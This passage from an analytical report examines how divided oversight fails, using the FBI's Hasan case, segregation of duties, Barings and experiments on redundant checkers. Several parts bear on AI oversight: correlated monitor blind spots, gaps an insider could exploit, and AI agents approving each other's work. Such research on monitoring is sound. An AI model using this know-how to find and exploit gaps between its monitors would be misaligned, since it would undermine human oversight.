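But the agent and the analyst did not have time to search for every sender's earlier messages. The agent spent about three hours a day on the Aulaqi material, and the analyst spent about 40 percent of his time on the case. Between Hasan's first message and his last, on 16 June 2009, they reviewed 7,143 documents, an average of 65 to 70 per working day and at times as many as 132. About one document in 400 was Hasan's correspondence. From the previous year to the day of the shooting, they reviewed 29,041 documents, and nobody routinely checked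 their decisions.

When San Diego sent the lead, the software had no tool for linking a new message to earlier ones from the same person, so the agent relied on his memory and notes. The analyst kept a spreadsheet but did not add Hasan to it, because Hasan did not seem relevant to the Aulaqi case and was now Washington's concern. The unclear division of responsibility delayed action and also made the record less complete.

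Even someone who did search could have missed half the messages. When the Webster Commission searched the full text for Hasan's email address, it found only nine of the eighteen messages, although all of them contained the address. The search missed the others because the website's form had placed other characters next to the address. A search by participant found all eighteen. The commission's searches also sometimes took more than twenty seconds or failed, and one agent said the delays discouraged people from searching.

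People would still have made mistakes with better software. The commission cited research in which trained reviewers found only about 75 percent of relevant documents and agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time. Much of this research concerned documents in lawsuits, so it is only a rough guide to how often FBI staff miss a threat.

### How the messages looked at the time

Hasan's messages are much more alarming to someone who knows what he did. In early 2009 many people were writing to Aulaqi about everyday religious matters such as divorce and fasting. The FBI did not fully understand Aulaqi's ambitions to organise attacks until a man tried to blow up an airliner that Christmas. Hasan's first two messages asked for opinions and contained no open threat, and he wrote under his own name on a subject close to his research. The San Diego agent read the offers of money as offers to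 help run the website, and the passage on suicide bombing as an account of someone else's view.

The Webster Commission disagreed with some of these readings, but it would not call them unreasonable without seeing them in the context of nearly 20,000 other documents. It also declined to guess whether different decisions would have prevented the shooting. It read the 184 emails that survived in Hasan's main account from the two weeks before the attack and found no evidence of imminent violence. In one, he told his brother what to do with his money if he died, an ordinary precaution for a soldier about to leave for Afghanistan.

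Other criticisms do not depend on hindsight. San Diego's staff called the assessment inadequate nearly five months before the shooting. In September 2009, also before the shooting, the FBI issued a list of minimum steps for such assessments, including a search of the message database, which Washington had not done. The commission considered the ninety-day delay unreasonable. It also considered the decision not to interview Hasan flawed, because FBI agents often interview people without revealing the real reason.

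After the shooting, the Washington supervisor said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages. He was speaking with hindsight, but his claim is plausible, because Hasan's offers of money and continued efforts to reach Aulaqi would have been hard to explain as research. A single record of the messages would probably have led the FBI to look more closely at Hasan, but it might not have stopped him. Lieberman and Collins go further and argue that the FBI and the Defense Department together knew enough to detect his radicalisation. They rely heavily on what his army colleagues had seen, and accept that neither organisation had specific information about the attack.

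### No sign that Hasan used the gap

Abedi, Kerviel and Hanssen each learned something about how the oversight of them was divided and exploited it. Nothing suggests that Hasan did, or that he even knew the FBI was reading his messages to Aulaqi, let alone that two of its offices disagreed about him. He gave Aulaqi his address and telephone number and told him how to find his photograph online. Nobody from the FBI approached him, so he had no obvious way to learn whether anyone had noticed the messages.

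The Webster Commission could not establish why he went back to the website's form in May, after switching to ordinary email in February. These changes could look like evasion, since the form made some of his messages harder to find, but he had used the form from the start.

Fort Hood therefore shows that heavy workloads, professional courtesy and unclear rules can create a serious gap even when no adversary is trying to create one. The case provides no evidence about whether an insider could exploit such a gap, and a single case cannot show how often warning signs like Hasan's lead to harm.

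### What the FBI changed

The Webster Commission considered what several of the FBI's reforms would have done if they had been in place earlier.

| Reform | What it requires or provides | Likely effect on the Hasan case |
|---|---|---|
| End of discretionary leads | The receiving office must take some action | None, because San Diego would still have left the choice of action to Washington |
| Minimum steps for assessments | Staff must search the message database when a subject may have emailed someone under investigation | Possibly significant |
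| Notice to the Defense Department | The FBI reports any terrorism assessment of military personnel | Unknown, because it would have depended on the department's response |
| Automatic links between emails | Reviewers can see related emails more easily | Limited, because the links would have missed Hasan's first seven messages |
| Extra review of the most important intelligence | Other staff examine material that a field office has collected | Uncertain without better software and quality checks |

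The commission made 18 recommendations but did not recommend disciplining anyone, partly because the staff had broken no written rule. It wanted the FBI to state in writing that the receiving office is responsible for a lead, and that disputes must go up the chain of command and, if necessary, to headquarters. Lieberman and Collins wanted headquarters to look for disagreements between offices instead of waiting to hear about them. The commission also proposed that officers on loan should not lead investigations of their own agency's employees, because the Washington officer may have been too deferential to the army.

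A rule about ownership would not have been enough by itself, because the Washington task force did make a decision about Hasan, and clearer ownership might only have confirmed its right to do so. The San Diego task force already believed the decision was wrong, so the rule about disputes addresses the failure more directly. That rule still works only if someone is willing to challenge a colleague, so the senators' proposal for a more active headquarters is a useful addition.

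The commission also recommended that supervisors assign routine leads within two weeks, that staff complete them within 90 days, and that headquarters audit both deadlines. It warned that work done on time is not necessarily done well. An audit of the deadlines would have caught the supervisor's delay of nearly fifty days, but it would have passed the four-hour assessment, because the officer completed it on the ninetieth day.

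## Segregation of duties: how it works and where it fails

Unlike the two task forces in the Hasan case, which divided responsibility for him by accident, many organisations deliberately divide sensitive processes so that nobody can carry one out alone. This practice, called segregation of duties, works well against a dishonest employee who has no accomplice. But it is designed to limit what people can do, and an organisation that divides the work of noticing problems in the same way can create gaps between teams.

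### A payment in four steps

Suppose a company buys goods in four steps: adding the supplier to its records, placing an order, confirming that the goods have arrived, and releasing the payment. An employee who handled all four could invent a supplier, order imaginary goods, confirm their arrival, and send the money to a personal account.

Even two steps can be too many for one person, depending on which two they are.

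| Steps one person holds | What that person could do | Separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Add supplier and release payment | Create a sham supplier and pay it | Yes |
| Place order and release payment | Buy things for private use with company money | Yes |
| Place order and confirm receipt | Order from an accomplice and report a delivery that never came | Yes |
| Confirm receipt and release payment | Pay in full for missing goods in return for a bribe | Yes |
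| Add supplier and place order | Send business to a relative's overpriced company | Preferably |
| Add supplier and confirm receipt | Report false deliveries from a sham supplier, if someone else orders from it | Less urgent |

Ordering, confirming receipt and paying must therefore go to three different people. The buyer or the warehouse clerk can also add suppliers, so three people are enough for all four steps. A firm with only two office workers needs another check, such as an owner who reads the bank statements.

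Segregation of duties doesn't protect a step that nobody thought to divide, and one common fraud needs only one such step. Someone who can edit supplier records replaces a supplier's bank account number with their own. The buyer then orders real goods, the warehouse confirms the delivery, and the accountant pays a genuine invoice into the thief's account. Many companies now divide that first step by making a second person approve any change to bank details.

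### Two keys and separate roles

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s and usually call it separation of duty. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a principle they called separation of privilege. They credited the British computer scientist Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. In the same passage, reprinted in Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, they explain that if separate people, organisations or programs each look after one key, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. The benefit disappears if someone keeps both keys together.

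David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business records in 1987. Military computer security was mainly about keeping secrets, but companies worried more about someone falsifying their accounts. Clark and Wilson proposed two defences. Well-formed transactions let staff change data only through programs that keep the records consistent with one another. Separation of duty is meant to keep the records consistent with the physical world. A program can check that an invoice matches an order, but not that the goods are in the warehouse. If different people handle each part of the purchase, more than one person has to support a false record.

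This argument assumes that each person checks the facts independently. A warehouse clerk who confirms deliveries by copying the invoice adds a second signature but no new information. The SEC had the same problem when both of its examination teams relied on Madoff's trading records.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) describes two main ways to enforce the separation. Static separation fixes in advance what each person may do, so a buyer can never release payments. Dynamic separation keeps a history of each transaction, so an employee may order one delivery and pay for another, but may not do both for the same delivery. Dynamic separation is more flexible, especially in a small office, but it requires a reliable history. In 1990, Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy in commercial use that mechanisms based on the US Defense Department's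 criteria for secure computers could not enforce alone.

Static separation has a loophole when people change jobs. Li and colleagues imagine an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses his permission to order and then gains permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. The company can prevent this by closing his unfinished orders before letting him pay, or by keeping a history of them. Neither measure removes what an employee learned in the earlier job. Kerviel kept his knowledge of the bank's controls when he moved from trading assistant to trader.

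Large organisations usually give permissions to roles, such as buyer or accountant, and assign people to those roles. To separate duties, they declare some roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. Some systems apply a weaker rule that only stops people from using both roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that this does not separate duties, because an employee can place an order, log out, log in under the other role and pay for it.

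### Counting the people

Formally, the policy applies to a task that requires *n* permissions. It prohibits any group of fewer than *k* people from holding all *n* permissions between them, where *k* is at least two and no more than *n*.

For the purchase above, *n* is four. Suppose the company sets *k* at three and gives out these permissions:

- Anna can add suppliers and place orders.
- Ben can confirm receipts and release payments.
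- Carla can place orders.

Nobody can complete a purchase alone, but Anna and Ben can together, which breaks the company's policy. The company can fix this by moving Ben's permission to release payments to Carla. Any two of the three would then lack a permission they need: Anna and Ben couldn't release payments, Anna and Carla couldn't confirm receipt, and Ben and Carla couldn't add a supplier.

But Carla can now both place orders and release payments, one of the pairs of duties a company most needs to separate. The headcount rule allows this because it applies to the whole task, not to individual steps, as *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) explains. So the company needs a second policy, under which no one person may hold the permissions for both ordering and paying. The purchasing example in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* combines the same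 two rules.

Checking three employees takes a moment, but the work can grow very quickly. In a company of 1,000 people, a computer that tries every possible group must check 499,500 pairs when *k* is three and about 41 billion groups of four when *k* is five.

Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a separation policy holds is coNP-complete in general. A computer can quickly confirm that a given group of employees breaks the policy by combining their permissions, but no known method can quickly rule out such a group in every case. The proof uses set covering, a hard problem that asks whether a limited number of sets can together include every item on a list. Here the items are permissions, each employee's permissions form a set, and the limit is *k* − 1 employees. A fast way to check every separation policy would therefore also solve every set-covering problem quickly.

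This is usually manageable, because the difficulty grows steeply only with *k*. For an ordinary two-person rule, the computer checks each employee in turn.

A computer can easily check role exclusions at any size, because it again needs to look at only one person's roles at a time. Checking whether the exclusions achieve the original policy is hard. Li and colleagues proved that this problem is also coNP-complete, even when the exclusions involve only pairs of roles and the policy requires only two people. Suppose a company makes "buyer" and "accountant" mutually exclusive, and an administrator later lets buyers release small payments to save time. Every employee still obeys the exclusion, but any buyer can now order something inexpensive and release the payment too.

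Li and colleagues warn about such changes. They also complain that a widely used American standard calls the role exclusions themselves "static separation of duty", which makes it easy to confuse the method with the goal. The check can still be practical, since they show how to translate it into a logic problem that existing software often solves well. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that a related safety problem, in a newer model that grants access according to people's attributes, is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm was much faster than trying every possibility, but realistic examples with mutually exclusive attributes brought it close to its worst case.

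### Standards, law and nuclear weapons

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of security measures published by NIST, the US government's standards agency. Its control on separation of duties, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify and document which duties it needs to separate, and to set people's access permissions accordingly. A minor update to the catalogue in August 2025 left AC-5 unchanged.

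AC-5 leaves the organisation to choose which duties to separate, but the accompanying guidance gives examples. One is that staff who administer access should not also administer audits, because they could grant themselves a forbidden permission and then remove the evidence.

Dual authorisation is a separate control that requires two authorised people to approve an action before it can go ahead. NIST suggests rotating the people to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organisations to consider the danger of delay when public safety depends on an immediate response. NIST recommends that data passing between security zones go through independent software filters built on different code, so that the same fault is less likely to affect both.

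In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives listed companies a legal reason to separate financial duties. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Managers must assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on it. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving managers or other employees with a significant role in those controls. The Act does not list which duties a company must separate, but a company will struggle to persuade an auditor that its accounts are reliable if one employee can make payments, record them and check the records.

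The American armed forces apply a particularly strict version to nuclear weapons. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or certain of its components, and each must be able to recognise when the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. Otherwise, one might watch the other commit sabotage without realising it. In missile launch centres, two officers must also turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to operate. The rule covers handling and launching the weapons but not the decision to use them, which American practice leaves to the president alone.

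### Barings: a trader in charge of his own records

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank. Barings allowed him to profit from small price differences between exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, which it considered low-risk. From 1992 he also made large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds. He was both head trader and head of the back office, which processed the paperwork, so he could place a bet, alter the record and hide the losses in a secret account.

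After Barings collapsed on 26 February 1995, an official inquiry produced the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Because the Bank of England had supervised Barings, the inquiry separated some of its own duties by having the board's independent members review the role of the British regulators, with help from specialists outside the Bank.

Kenneth Clarke, the chancellor of the exchequer, told the Commons that Leeson's hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). They had reached £827 million when the bank failed. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's recorded capital at about £350 million, so Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses at the end of 1994.

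Barings' internal auditors had already recommended, in August 1994, that Leeson should no longer run the back office. IIA-Australia, a professional body for internal auditors, reports that they thought his control of both offices gave him too much power and created a significant risk that he would override the controls. According to The Independent, they wanted the change made immediately, but a series of senior meetings from October onwards produced no action. The outside auditor in Singapore still judged the controls there satisfactory for 1994, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the lack of segregation.

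Leeson did not control every step, however. Barings managers in London released most of the money that covered his losses, thinking they were lending it to clients. They sent more than £300 million in these supposed loans, against collateral of only about £31 million. Nobody independently checked whether the requests were valid, and the credit committee never formally considered the loans. Clarke said that if the managers had examined the information supporting the requests, they should have discovered it was meaningless.

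London also had some information about the secret account, but nobody analysed it. Leeson nominally reported to several managers, and none of them accepted responsibility for his activities in 1994. The confusion over responsibility was much the same as in the Hasan case, although here it concerned the supervision of one employee over a whole year.

Leeson ran the office that should have been questioning him. A separate back office might still have missed his fraud, as Société Générale's missed Kerviel's. But Kerviel at least had to answer controllers' questions, and each one gave the bank another chance to catch him.

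The inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he acted alone. It could not obtain some documents in Singapore for legal reasons, and he declined to cooperate. Barings is strong evidence for segregating duties, but weaker evidence that an insider can exploit a boundary between two monitors, because the most important boundary was missing in Singapore.

### When the second person does not help

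Segregation of duties is mainly a defence against people acting alone. NIST describes its aim as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". If a policy requires three people, three people who agree can still defeat it, and fewer may be enough if they can deceive the others.

The protection also depends on whether a dishonest employee can choose an accomplice. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in a hundred would join a fraud. If the company assigns approvers at random, a dishonest buyer has a 1 percent chance of getting a willing one. If the buyer can choose from 50 approvers, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one is willing. The buyer must still find that person without alarming the others, but a company that lets employees choose their own approvers loses much of the protection. Rotating approvers helps break up partnerships, though a patient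 buyer may be able to wait for a willing approver's turn.

A senior manager who can promote or dismiss both people in a two-person process may be able to override it without an accomplice, by ordering them to approve a transaction. The record will then show two proper approvals. Computer administrators can override the separation in a different way, by changing who holds each role. At BCCI, Abedi had designed the structure himself, so dividing duties among his subordinates could do little to restrain him.

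Some overrides are legitimate, for example when someone's life is in danger. NIST advises organisations to define in advance who may override access controls and under what conditions, and to audit each use. That audit will have little value if the auditor answers to the manager who used the override. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses part of this problem by requiring that outside auditors be told about fraud by managers, but it relies on senior managers to report the fraud.

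Approval without scrutiny is harder to detect, because the formal policy sets the number of approvers but not how carefully they must look. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment". If an approver ignores that opportunity, the computer still records the same approval.

The presence of a second person can even make the first less careful, as when two clinicians each left a test result for the other to handle. A payment clerk may assume that the buyer has checked the supplier, while the buyer assumes that the clerk will. Approvers need to know what they are responsible for checking, and they need some evidence that does not come from the person asking for approval, which Barings' London office lacked.

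### Permissions that add up across systems

Separation can also break down even when every computer system enforces its own rules correctly. An employee might be able to add suppliers in the purchasing system and release payments on the bank's website. If neither system records both permissions, no check within either one will reveal the conflict. This is a form of scattered evidence in which the scattered items are permissions rather than suspicious acts.

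Such combinations can build up over years. Someone who moves from purchasing to accounts may keep their old access for a few weeks to help a successor, and then nobody removes it. NIST warns that violations "can span systems and application domains" and tells organisations to consider all their systems together. It also recommends regular reviews of whether people still need their permissions. But a department that reviews only its own system may approve a permission that looks harmless there and is dangerous in combination with a permission in another system.

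The organisation must also count people rather than accounts. An employee with two usernames, or with a colleague's password, can pass as two people. The user ID of Kerviel's assistant, for example, could not by itself prove who had decided on the adjustments recorded under it. Similarly, two AI agents that approve each other's work may be copies of the same model.

### Dividing action and dividing evidence

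Segregation of duties divides the power to act. If a payment needs three people, any one of them can stop it, even without knowing what the others know. But to detect a fraud, someone often has to put several facts together.

Suppose the *n* permissions in the formal policy are replaced with *n* pieces of evidence. Under the policy, it would then take at least *k* people to put all the evidence together. This is a good way to protect a secret, because no smaller group can reveal all of it. But when the evidence is about an insider, the policy protects the insider, because at least *k* monitors must share what they know before anyone can see the whole case.

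In a hypothetical case, a buyer favours a friend's company. The clerk who maintains the supplier records knows the company opened its bank account only last month. The warehouse staff know its deliveries are often a few boxes short. The accountant knows its invoices always fall just below the amount that requires a director's signature. All of them have kept to their separate duties, and each knows something odd that could easily have an innocent explanation, but segregation of duties does not require them to share what they know.

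The method brings some evidence together. Before releasing a payment, a careful accountant compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, and may find that the delivery never arrived. But this comparison covers only one payment, so it does not show how a supplier or employee behaves over many. Société Générale's controllers were similarly limited when they checked Kerviel's trades.

NIST's catalogue also separates the two tasks. It lists AC-5 under access control, and measures for correlating information and coordinating the response to insider threats under incident response. An organisation could therefore follow AC-5 closely and still leave its evidence scattered.

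An organization can often divide power and still combine evidence, because permission to read a record can be separate from permission to change it. An internal auditor could see every supplier record, order, delivery and payment without being able to create or approve any of them. The auditor could look for patterns across these records, while a purchase would still need three other people. This works well for most invoices. It is riskier when read access alone is valuable to an insider, as access to the FBI's case files was to Hanssen.

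### The economists' case for separate regulators

Another good reason to divide the monitoring itself is that monitors may be corrupt. A single regulator that knows everything about a firm can hide it all in return for a favour.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models this problem mathematically. The regulators in the model pursue their own interests and may make secret deals with the firm they regulate. To prevent such deals, the government has to make honest reporting more attractive, which can be costly. Splitting the regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring between them leaves each regulator with less freedom to abuse its position. Competition between the regulators also makes collusion easier to prevent, and society is better off as a result.

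The result holds under different assumptions about the firm's preferences and the order of events. But it requires the regulators' secret offers to be "safe", which Laffont and Martimort define as acceptable to the firm whatever its private characteristics. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) describes a related model in which having two regulators instead of one reduced the profit the firm could make from its private information, but also made the outcome less economically efficient.

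These models support using separate monitors when the main danger is that one of them will be bribed. The models are less helpful when honest monitors each hold a piece of evidence that looks harmless. In that case nobody recognises the problem, so removing the temptation to hide it would not help. Much therefore depends on whether the monitors look at different parts of the evidence or can each examine all of it.

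*Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) describes an example of overlapping monitors in American competition law. In 1914, Congress created the Federal Trade Commission with powers very close to those the Justice Department already had. The official reason was that the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont point out that a specialised bureau inside the department would have solved that problem, and they think it plausible that Congress wanted the agencies to compete so that neither would have too much discretion.

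Two agencies with overlapping powers can each investigate a whole case, whereas BCCI's two auditors each had access to only part of the bank. Overlap costs more because the agencies may duplicate work, and each may expect the other to act. But it offers some protection when one monitor is corrupt or has its own reasons to stay silent, as the Bank of England had over BCCI.

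## Experiments on whether more checkers catch more

Overlapping monitors cost more than a single one, so it matters how much more each extra monitor catches. In theory, a few mediocre monitors can together perform as well as a very good one if their mistakes are independent, meaning that an act one monitor misses is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Researchers have tested for this independence among programmers, nurses, image inspectors and AI models, and it has rarely held.

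### The arithmetic of several monitors

Suppose three independent monitors each catch 60 percent of harmful acts, and their organisation investigates whenever any of them raises an alarm. An act escapes only if all three miss it. Each misses 40 percent, so 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, of harmful acts escape and 93.6 percent are caught. If the organisation investigates only when all three raise an alarm, it catches 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent, far less than one monitor would catch alone.

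Waiting for agreement does reduce false alarms. If each of the three monitors also flags 2 percent of harmless acts by mistake, the chance that none of them flags a given harmless act is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1 percent. A team that investigates every alarm would therefore look into 5.9 percent of harmless acts, nearly three times as many as with one monitor.

| When the organisation investigates | Harmful acts caught | Harmless acts flagged |
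|---|---|---|
| The only monitor raises an alarm | 60% | 2% |
| Any of three monitors raises an alarm | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three raise an alarm | 64.8% | 0.12% |
| All three raise an alarm | 21.6% | 0.0008% |

An organisation might reasonably open an inquiry after one alarm but want more monitors to agree before dismissing someone. All these rules treat a monitor's answer as yes or no, and ignore what an organisation can gain by adding up weak signals.

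Now suppose that 20 percent of harmful acts are invisible to all three monitors, perhaps because they happen on a system that none of them records. If each monitor still catches 60 percent of all harmful acts, it must catch 75 percent of the visible ones (0.6 ÷ 0.8). All three miss a visible act 1.6 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so together they catch 98.4 percent of the visible acts. Because visible acts are only 80 percent of the total, the three monitors together catch about 79 percent of all harmful acts.

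Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each still catches 60 percent of harmful acts. Adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot would not fix it either, since the share caught would rise only from 78.8 to 79.7 percent. Adding one that caught only 30 percent of harmful acts, but caught those in the blind spot as often as any others, would raise the share to 85 percent.

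Even the 79 percent holds only while harmful acts fall into the blind spot by chance, and not because an insider has found it.

Monitors that share a blind spot make correlated errors, meaning they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Experiments can measure how common these errors are.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem early, with a method called N-version programming. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs' outputs differed.

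In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

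The 27 programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. The paper's statistics imply that there would have been only about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered only one of the two angles at which they do, 0 and 180 degrees. Keeping the students apart could not prevent these faults, because the problem had the same difficult parts for everyone. Shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program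 by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of them had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that voting might be less effective than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

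A repeat of the experiment with AI supports both halves of that conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, AI model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

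They then let the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and about two-thirds of the trios never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average would have dropped below one. Voting was still well worthwhile, since writing two more programs takes little effort when an AI agent does the work.

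In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve AI models, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Changing the language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model. Even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

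### Nurses who checked each other's doses

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose of medicine before the first nurse gives it. The check is independent only if the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer.

Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney shadowed 298 nurses in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but the nurses did one for only 36, or 1 percent. In 92.5 percent of cases, two nurses checked together, but one first told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. A nurse who has just heard "five millilitres" may see that amount in the syringe even if it holds a different amount.

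These checks made no measurable difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without one. The errors ranged from wrong doses to departures from hospital procedure, and the reviewer who identified them did not know which doses a second nurse had checked. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

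When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the error rate for those doses was lower, at 29 per 100 instead of 37. A colleague may check more carefully when a nurse asks for help than when a rule requires it. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so the doses may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The Sydney nurses made only 43 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have helped.

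Other research on medicines has also been inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found thirteen studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the thirteen studies measured harm to patients, and only three of the thirteen reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from prompted ones.

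Results from a simulated emergency were more encouraging. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check noticed planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs not told to. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and most of the pairs told to double-check still missed the errors.

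Working conditions help explain why hospitals struggle to get the checks they ask for. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. A nurse in a hurry saves time by telling a colleague the answer, but the colleague's check is then no longer independent. The SEC's second examination team had the same weakness when it relied on Madoff's records, though the paperwork in both cases would show two checks.

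### People who watched less because someone else was watching

Adding a second checker can also make the first one work less hard. Psychologists call this social loafing, and have found that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by the psychologist Dietlind Cymek, tested this on people supervising an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and some had a partner monitoring the same system. Among those with partners, one group expected to be evaluated only as a team, while another expected feedback on their individual performance.

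People who expected only a team evaluation checked the system less often and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. People who expected individual feedback worked about as hard as people working alone, and their teams did find more failures.

Loafing by itself might not have cancelled the whole benefit of a partner. If a person working alone finds 60 percent of failures and loafing cuts that by a quarter, to 45 percent, two people checking independently would still find about 70 percent between them. The partners may therefore also have missed many of the same failures, or the people working alone may already have been finding nearly all of them.

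Loafing is less of a problem in some kinds of work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists look for tumours in mammograms. Each experiment compared about 20 people working alone with 40 working in pairs, where one person inspected the images after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither loafed, and people in pairs spent longer searching than people working alone. When the second inspector could see the marks, he or she searched for less time but found as many targets as the first and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

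This is evidence against a general rule that checkers should never see each other's work. But the effect of seeing it depends on how much the second checker trusts the first. Cymek describes an earlier proofreading experiment in which people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked the document, but not when a less reliable colleague had. A monitor with an excellent record may therefore get the least scrutiny, although its rare mistakes need a second look as much as any other monitor's.

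People tend to miss targets that rarely appear, even when they search alone. Airports respond by inserting fake weapons into some of baggage screeners' X-ray images. This gives screeners more targets to find, and a supervisor could also use the results to give each screener feedback.

### More guards and less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that adding people could make things worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gave three reasons why this might reduce security.

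An added guard could be working with the attackers and may use their access to do more harm than the other guards can prevent. If one guard in 100 were corrupt, a force of five would have about a 5 percent chance of including one, and a force of 20 about an 18 percent chance. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to respond, as in Cymek's experiment. Managers who feel better protected may take greater risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

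Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards are not independent parts of a machine, but showed how much Sagan's illustration of shirking depended on its assumptions. Sagan supposed that one guard working alone would be 75 percent effective, and that each extra guard would lower everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried reductions of 15 percent and 5 percent of the current level for each extra guard. The table shows the resulting effectiveness of the whole force.

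| Guards | Everyone loses 15 points per extra guard | Everyone loses 15 percent | Everyone loses 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. Bunn's implies that extra guards help at first and then stop making much difference. Nobody had published data showing which assumption was right, but Bunn thought it implausible that adding guards would make a force useless, because so many facilities employ large guard forces.

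Bunn also pointed out that more guards can make an organisation safer from its own staff, because a site needs enough people before it can require two of them for every critical task. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 probably would not be. Guards who believe they can win are also less likely to run away. But Bunn added dangers that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that hires in a hurry may do weaker background checks, and one that extends shifts will have tired guards. Interviews with guards at some American nuclear plants suggested that both were happening.

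Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system on a computer, and the results supported two of Sagan's three arguments. But a simulation's results follow from its assumptions, so they cannot show how much real guards shirk. Bunn had suggested measuring this in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know they are being tested may not shirk as they would on an ordinary night.

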